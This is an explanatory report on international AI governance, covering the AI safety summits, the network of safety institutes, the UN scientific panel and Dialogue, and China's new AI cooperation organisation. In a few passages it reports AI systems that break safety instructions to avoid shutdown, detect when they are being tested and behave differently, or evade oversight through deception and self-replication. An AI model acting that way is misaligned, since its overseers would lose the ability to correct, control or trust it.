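The countries at Bletchley Park agreed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Besides misuse, they named "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that do not do what people want. They also called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". The text does not mention extinction. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noted this in a discussion of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, but still graded the wording "maybe B+" because it was slightly stronger than the reader had expected.

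The declaration was not binding. Governments promised to study the risks together, to develop their own policies, which might differ, and to meet again. The British government called the text a "landmark agreement" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and it was unusual for the United States and China to sign the same statement about catastrophic risk. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the heads of leading AI companies, who accepted that governments should help to test new models before release.

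South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit six months later. According to The Korea Times (2024), it added innovation and inclusion as goals. The ministers' statement was still more specific about danger than the Bletchley text, and it describes loss of control in more detail than any other summit text. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for instance through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation" (copying and changing itself without permission).

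The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen organisations made similar promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Samsung and a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, although China's government signed neither of the Seoul texts. The companies promised to set thresholds and publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. According to The Korea Times, they also promised not to develop AI that humans cannot control if they could not mitigate the risks. But each company decides where its thresholds lie and whether a model has crossed them, and faces no penalty for breaking its promises. Only some of the sixteen published a framework in time.

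France hosted the next meeting, with India as co-chair, and changed its subject from safety to "action". The participants' statement set six priorities, including access to AI in poorer countries, the future of work and the environment. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose. The Paris summit launched an incubator for "public interest" AI projects and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency.

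The United States declined to sign, and so did the United Kingdom, which had started the series. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States gave no immediate reason and that a British spokesperson said the country would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest". The British government also complained that the text did not adequately address national security. Some other countries may have signed after the summit, since Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61, three more than the Canadian copy lists.

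New Delhi hosted the "impact" summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). When the summit's declaration appeared, Agence France-Presse counted 86 countries and two organisations endorsing it (*Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, Daily Sabah, 2026). The Indian ministry's list now includes four more countries. Endorsers included the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

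The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. Governments instead agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, noted that this wording matched the Trump administration's position. Most of the text concerns skills, access to computing, and economic growth. The summit's new initiatives are all voluntary. The one closest to the summits' original subject, safety, is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

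The series has no charter or permanent secretariat, so each host largely chooses the subject. Britain invited countries to discuss frontier risk, while France and India had their own industries to promote and wanted to bring in countries with more immediate worries and no frontier developers. The larger membership probably made strong language harder to agree on, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Nearly as many countries signed the detailed ministerial statement in Seoul as had signed at Bletchley, and the Bletchley signatories already included China and the United States.

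The next summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the use of AI for prosperity as the first priority and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the second, which brings back the word "safe". The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported.

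### How one testing body became a network

Before 2023, governments largely had to rely on developers to tell them whether a new model was dangerous. Britain then hired its own experts for a £100 million government task force, which began work in the spring of 2023. At the Bletchley summit, the task force became the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. For example, its staff ask a model for help with a biological weapon or let it attack a simulated computer network. They report their findings to the developer and the government. Developers provide access voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop a release.

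Other governments copied the idea quickly. The United States announced an institute during the Bletchley summit, Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed in November 2024. The EU assigned the work to the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum to develop tests together. They later jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

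At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". That network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* describes plans to "drive technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance" and to include countries at every stage of development. The members act within the mandates their own governments have given them.

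The British and American institutes and the international network then dropped "safety" from their names. Within days of the Paris summit, the British institute became the AI Security Institute. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* linked that change to a sharper focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects "evolving priorities" and that Britain now coordinates the network. Singapore, Canada and South Korea still have safety institutes.

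A new name does not show that the work changed. When Britain renamed its institute, the government said it would concentrate on crime and on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. This brought the institute closer to the concerns of 2023. The network's change went further, because measuring what AI can do is useful to a government whether it fears the technology or wants to sell it. The broader description also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* shows the American standards agency promoting the network's work under its new name.

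### What the network does

The members mostly work on testing methods. Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results, for example because one gave it more time, better tools or clearer instructions. If a model fails to produce a working cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have brought the skill out. Evaluators call the effort to bring it out "elicitation". Governments cannot agree that a model is dangerous until they can compare results, so they have to agree on testing methods before they can set common limits.

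In February 2026 the members published their points of agreement. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises them. The members said evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report their methods so that others can repeat it, and state how uncertain the results are. They also said evaluators should test in several languages, because safeguards that work in English may fail in others. The members could not agree on how uniform test reports should be. They also left open how much to publish about a dangerous ability, since details that let another team repeat a test could help someone misuse the model.

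They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. By then the network had completed its first guidance document. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as advice for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, elicitation and keeping records. Three members also published their own answers to the open questions. The Canadian institute, for example, argued that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method but withhold data on weapons and details of how they got past a model's safeguards.

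The network has also run joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who designs and runs shared evaluations, identifies three published exercises and found no later one:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in several languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

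The report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants examined how well a model's safeguards worked in each language and how well it explained a refusal. They also checked whether an AI model could reliably grade the answers. A national institute would struggle to do this alone, since few have staff who can judge a harmful answer in both Telugu and Korean.

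The third exercise dealt with agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants tested two models as agents in nine languages. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then reviewed the same behaviour with those judgements in view. Britain led the cybersecurity part, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part. The participants wrote in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that results and capabilities "are not the primary focus", because they first wanted to learn how to test agents.

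Governments therefore cannot use the exercises to determine which models are too dangerous to release. Two members, Britain and the United States, came closest to this by testing models before release, but they did so outside the network's joint exercises. Smaller groups have continued to test together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart gave agents twelve realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent can complete a task correctly but mishandle private data in the process, which a company would miss if it checked only whether the task was complete.

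### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley signatories also wanted a shared account of the evidence, so that governments would argue from the same facts. The UK commissioned Bengio to lead a report. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes too fast for an annual report, Bengio's team also publishes shorter updates. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), for example, covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risk.

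More than a hundred experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. The UK government says it asked the countries invited to Bletchley for nominees. Panel members comment on technical points, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

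Governments approve the summary of each report by the UN's climate panel line by line, which gives them a chance to weaken it but also makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later. Bengio and his colleagues can write what they think the evidence supports without this approval, but a government that dislikes the result can ignore it.

In Seoul, leaders said they intended to draw on work like Bengio's report when setting their national policies and, where appropriate, to bring those policies closer together. The 2026 edition came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit so that it could inform the discussions there, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). But the final declarations from Paris and New Delhi do not mention the report. Officials may still use it in their own work, although this is difficult to trace.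 The UN's new scientific panel, which answers to a much larger membership, may succeed it.

### What outlasted the declarations

Many observers think the summits produced little except words. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the New Delhi summit, Anton Leicht argues that Britain lost control of the agenda once other countries began to care about AI for their own reasons, and that France then removed safety from it. He thinks this was likely from the start, because the United States can regulate the leading developers through its own institutions and needs little from other countries, while the countries that would most like to constrain Washington and Beijing have no leverage over them. People who still want the summits to succeed are also frustrated. Those consulted for the *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, complained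 that the meetings agree on principles and never carry them out.

The record on severe risk supports the critics. Governments came closest to agreeing on a common limit in Seoul, where ministers planned to propose thresholds, but the next two declarations contain none. Some campaigners now want a treaty to halt superintelligence, but none of the four summits endorsed one.

Defenders reply that the summits mattered mainly for what they produced besides the declarations. They gave governments a reason and a deadline to set up institutes, led companies to publish safety frameworks that outsiders can now hold them to, and started a scientific report that has continued after several of the governments that requested it left office. Leicht doubted that the institutes could be a platform for meaningful agreements, because the United States had come close to closing its own. However, the American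 institute survived under another name, and in July 2026 the network still had all ten of its original members.

The network of safety institutes is good evidence that the summits left something lasting, but it does not show that governments can restrain a dangerous model together. Its members have agreed on how to measure a model but have not tried to agree on what a government should do with the result. Only the EU, through the AI Office, can order a developer to cooperate and fine it for refusing, under the AI Act. The other institutes depend on the goodwill of companies and on budgets that their governments can cut, so a new administration in one country could damage the network more than any dispute at a summit.

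## AI as a matter for all states: the United Nations

The network of AI safety institutes has ten members, compared with the UN's 193. People almost everywhere use the same chatbots and would suffer from the same AI catastrophe, but most of their governments had no say in the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima code or the Bletchley Declaration. The UN's trade and development agency reported in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took no part in the main discussions about governing AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, cites this figure, though it has probably fallen because 90 countries have since endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

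Supporters of a larger role for the UN argue that rules written by a small group are unfair to everyone else and likely to be worse. The panel gives examples of problems that a small group could miss. Safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile-money services in local languages. Translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which at least seven million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

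Governments are also more likely to follow rules that they helped to write. The OECD and the G7 can consult outsiders, but only a body that includes every state can claim to speak for all of them. This is a good reason to hear every country, but the UN may still be unable to restrain a company in California or Hangzhou. Some UN members also use AI to watch their critics, so giving each state an equal vote does not ensure that all people are equally represented.

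António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has been the most prominent advocate of this view, and many developing countries and some richer ones share it. Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom opened a meeting of diplomats in February 2026 where speakers called the UN the only forum that gives all countries an equal seat, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

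In June 2023 Guterres said he favoured an AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. That October he appointed an advisory body of 39 experts to study the options. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend such an agency. It proposed lighter institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund to help poorer countries.

### From an ethics text to two new bodies

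UNESCO's members had already adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. According to the recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, or leave life-and-death decisions to it. The recommendation also covers education, the environment and gender equality. It is not legally binding, and UNESCO relies mostly on persuasion and advice to put it into practice. Dozens of countries have used UNESCO's method for assessing how ready they are to govern AI. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the others adopted the recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

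The UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The first, led by the United States in March, encourages governments to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", to use it for development, and to avoid systems that cannot be used in compliance with human-rights law. The second, led by China in July, focuses on training, technology and money for developing countries. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase widely understood as a complaint about American limits on chip exports. Each country supported the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, so the two rivals could support both without giving anything up.

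In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create the panel and the dialogue. The global fund is still only a proposal. Governments then negotiated for eleven months over how the two new bodies would work, and the Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. By then the plan had shrunk from the agency Guterres first suggested to a group of scientists and an annual meeting, which made it acceptable to almost everyone.

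### Who sits on the panel and what it may do

Under the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General publishes criteria for members, invites applications and recommends 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them for three years. Governments may suggest candidates. The Secretary-General must consider expertise in AI and related fields, and balance the membership by region, sex and level of technological development. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not exclude people who work for AI companies.

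In February 2026 the Assembly approved Guterres's list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from Africa, while no African government took part in the talks on the Council of Europe's treaty. The panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

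The panel reviews existing research. It cannot test a model itself or compel a company to hand over data. Each year it must write a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a safeguard often fails but should not tell them which law to pass. Governments do not approve the text. The panel may also publish shorter briefs on single subjects, and its co-chairs discuss its work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

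Neither the panel nor the dialogue may address military AI. This probably made agreement easier, but it prevents the only AI bodies in which every state has a place from considering some of the gravest dangers. The panel's first report left out autonomous weapons and the chemical and biological risks that concern armed forces.

### The report of July 2026

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. Its central finding is that governments that wait for good evidence about AI may get it too late to act, a problem the panel calls an evidence dilemma. The panel considers this serious because AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. Developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested,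 and may behave differently.

The panel warns bluntly about losing control of AI. It reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will do as they are told. It says the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel has members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, whose governments had all endorsed the much milder New Delhi Declaration five months earlier. The members serve in a personal capacity, so the report does not commit their governments, and none has to agree with every sentence. But the report shows that experts from rival countries can broadly agree on how to describe the danger.

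Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the two reports overlap heavily on these risks. The UN panel gives more attention to who benefits from AI and who makes decisions about it. By its figures, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. The panel argues that the "AI divide" therefore concerns influence as well as access. A country can use a foreign model every day without having any control over its safeguards or how well it works in local languages.

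Access to AI does not guarantee a benefit either. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the programme worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. AI's effects on work also vary between countries. In the United States, the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms. Danish researchers found almost no effect on jobs or wages.

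The panel could say much less about what governments should do. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company codes to binding laws, but found little evidence about which work. A minister could not learn from the report whether to copy the EU's AI Act, for example. The panel plans a brief on this question, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

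Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the report had not established that independence. The panel's descriptions can also come close to prescriptions. Its members called a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and suggested that the Secretary-General's proposed fund might help. Both suggestions are mild, but a government that distrusts the UN could see them as a UN body recommending a larger role for the UN.

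### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They had consulted widely beforehand, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

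*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a split in these consultations. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, Guterres asked for both and called for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They wrote it themselves, so no government has to accept it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

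- AI holds great promise for development but carries wide-ranging risks, and countries need the capacity to use it well, not access alone.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
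- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring existing efforts together.

Child protection is the most specific of these points. The panel had estimated that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes.

The agreement on human rights is weaker than it looks. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, compares governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to follow international human-rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Turkey. All of these countries have accepted human-rights texts elsewhere, so their silence does not mean they are opposed. But a government that made human rights its priority would probably have mentioned them.

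None of the four areas is devoted to safety, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes. The list also includes no limit on what developers may build, no sum of money and no deadline. The co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what a negotiation would have to settle. The EJIL analysis is more hopeful about access to technology, which came up in many statements and fits the UN's work on development.

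### The American objection

The United States sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, but it rejects the idea behind the meeting. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States opposes all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members, an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

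The objection has some force. Common rules for 193 countries could be slow to change in a field where models are out of date within months. They would also give governments that censor their own citizens a say in what AI systems may tell everyone else. A country that leads in AI has more to lose from such rules than one that does not develop it.

The American worry is partly about what the UN's panel and dialogue could become. The usual answer is that the panel cannot prescribe policy, the dialogue cannot bind states, and each state still makes its own law. That describes the two bodies only as they are today. Before Geneva, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the first two dialogues produce, among other things, a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. A better reply is that the United States can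 do more to prevent unwelcome rules by taking part, since other countries will still meet without it, either at the UN or in the organisation that China is founding.

### A forum that cannot decide

Other critics complain that the UN's bodies are too weak to matter. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, cannot adopt rules and produces a summary. The resolution provides no new budget, so the UN must support both bodies from existing resources, and delegates from poor countries may depend on voluntary donations to travel. After the Geneva meeting, campaigners and researchers gathered by the Global Network Initiative wanted to know more about how the organisers set the agenda, and feared that the global South's participation would be only symbolic.

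In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij writes that the Dialogue has legitimacy because every state belongs to it, but that this universal membership also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. He still thinks the equal standing of all countries is worth having, and that no summit or club can provide it.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) offers a more practical defence. It concedes that the UN cannot constrain the United States or China, but argues that other countries could still use it to agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, tests in many languages and a common way to report incidents. A developer in a small country could then show several governments that its product is safe without paying for a new certificate each time. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that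 countries agree on a minimum of this kind by 2027. This would help most states with everyday problems, but it would do little about a dangerous frontier model unless the United States and China, which build nearly all such models, joined in.

At the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), these will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Guterres will have left office by then, and Chatham House warns that his successor may care less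 about AI. The United States could ignore the two bodies, but it could not close them alone, because no country has a veto in the Assembly.

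## AI as a question of sovereignty and development: China's new organisation

Every country can be heard through the UN's panel and Dialogue, but neither has money to build data centres or train engineers. China's government thinks that is the help poorer countries need most, and in July 2026 it gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to provide it.

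China and many other governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America regard unequal access as the main injustice in AI. A clinic that cannot get a diagnostic tool fails patients today, while the catastrophes discussed at Bletchley may never happen. A country without AI also keeps falling further behind in farming, medicine and industry, and then has to buy from the countries that are ahead. In Shanghai, Xi Jinping warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", according to the text of his speech in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026).

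These governments also want each state to choose its own rules. What a chatbot may say about religion or politics depends on a country's laws and history, and officials in Brussels or Washington have no obvious right to decide that for Pakistan. Common rules could widen the gap if the leading countries write them, since large companies can afford expensive safety tests more easily than new competitors. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses the United States of seeking global rules that would keep other nations permanently behind.

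The last argument is that no state should have to pass a test of values to take part. Members of the Global Partnership on AI had to support the OECD's principles, including the one on democratic values, whereas a country can join the World Health Organization whatever its political system. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe a trade-off in which a club of like-minded states stays small so that its members can agree on more, while an open body accepts vaguer commitments so that more states will join.

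The main weakness of the argument is that sovereignty belongs to governments, so a journalist whose government tracks her with AI gains nothing from that government's freedom to choose the rules. Supporters can reply that excluding her country from international bodies would not protect her either, and would leave the country's clinics worse off.

### Who shares this view, and what they want

Governments that broadly accept this case have different priorities. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China when the UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue. 潘 (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, reported that Iraq's representative asked for fair access to AI and for developing countries to take a full part in shaping its governance, on the basis of sovereignty, fairness and transparency.

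BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued its own statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders also wanted fair access and respect for national rules, but they put the UN at the centre of AI governance. The African Union's continental strategy, from July 2024, is mostly a plan for Africa itself, to build up skills, data and computing power and create more tools in African languages. African governments pursued both development and rights in that strategy, which also covers bias and other harms to people.

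The new organisation appeals to its members for different reasons too. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, names technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software as the new organisation's main functions. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), written for Portuguese-speaking countries, emphasises joint research and unequal access. Brazil signed the agreement while drafting an AI law that resembles the EU's. India makes similar demands about access but has promoted them at its own summit.

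China's position is unusual because it has leading AI developers and most of the organisation's other members do not. It wants influence over technical standards and an end to US restrictions on sales of advanced chips. In his speech, Xi called for opposing "over stretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about those restrictions. Countries that have no use for the most advanced chips have less reason to care about this dispute.

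### China's rules at home

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has instead worked with other ministries on binding rules for particular services.

| In force since | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register influential algorithms with the regulator; let users turn recommendations off; do not use algorithms for unfair price differences |
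| January 2023 | Deepfakes and similar content | Label content that could mislead the public; remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
| August 2023 | Generative AI for the public | Uphold "core socialist values"; use lawful training data; undergo a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file; platforms must check for them |

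On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), from the news site ifeng.

Some of these ideas also appear in China's foreign proposals. In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always stay under human control. As the conference's chair, China published a statement on the opening day that added protection for personal information, ways to trace what AI agents do, and different treatment for different types and levels of risk. The 2023 rules on generative AI already provide for this graded supervision.

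Xi did not ask other countries to adopt China's most distinctive rules, such as registering algorithms, labelling generated content and assessing chatbots before release, and he did not mention socialist values. He came closest to raising them when he said that AI should not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations". China can keep its controls on speech without persuading anyone to copy them, as long as other states accept that each government decides such matters for itself. The EU took a different approach by negotiating a treaty that largely matches the AI Act.

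The 2023 rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can offer a chatbot in Kenya without following them. But if a developer trains a model to avoid subjects that Chinese censors forbid, the model may still avoid them in Kenya.

### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It is a short, non-binding list of principles: companies should obey the laws of the countries where they provide AI, governments should not form exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and developing countries should have a greater voice. China also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

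Over the next two years China won the General Assembly's support for its resolution on capacity-building and published an action plan on the same subject. But the UN's planned panel and Dialogue fell well short of a governing institution. At the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The government published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Guey and colleagues list its principles as benefit to people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and control, fairness, and open cooperation.

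China's foreign ministry described the proposal as a response to the wishes of the Global South, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025, and in June 2026 officials were still preparing to found the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

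No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (央视新闻, 2026). At least one more country had joined by 9 November, when China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (第一财经, 2026) reports that the ministry wants the organisation to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

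### The founding agreement

The most detailed public analysis of the agreement comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. These are the main terms he describes:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all states, with no stated criteria; the Council approves applications |
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Organs | A Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat; the Council may create other bodies |
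| Voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting; two-thirds of all members must attend |
| Funding | Annual contributions from members; donations from governments, companies, individuals and others, if the Council approves; income from joint projects |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice |

The organisation is meant to build a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, help countries develop skills and institutions, support joint research and open-source software, and cooperate with other international bodies. It is also meant to "align and coordinate" its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Unless members align voluntarily, this would conflict with the claim that each state should choose its own rules. The tasks Magliveras lists do not include making binding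 rules, although he thinks the organisation might adopt binding principles or guidelines.

Under the voting rules that Magliveras describes, China has no veto and could lose a vote, although as host and founder it will probably have more influence than any other member. In an organisation of 38 members, 26 would have to attend a meeting. If only those 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 members, fewer than half of the total, could pass a decision. If only three states belonged, two would be enough for a meeting, and both would have to agree. Magliveras warns that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement.

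Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union has ten classes and one more for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. It may accept donations only if they do not distort the organisation's purposes.

The agreement leaves some of the most important details open. Magliveras found nothing in it on the chair's powers. The Council still has to adopt financial regulations and set each member's contribution, so nobody can yet know how much the organisation will spend or whether most of the money will come from China.

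China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first founding member to ratify, and the agreement will enter into force after two more ratifications. The Council of Europe's treaty needs five in all.

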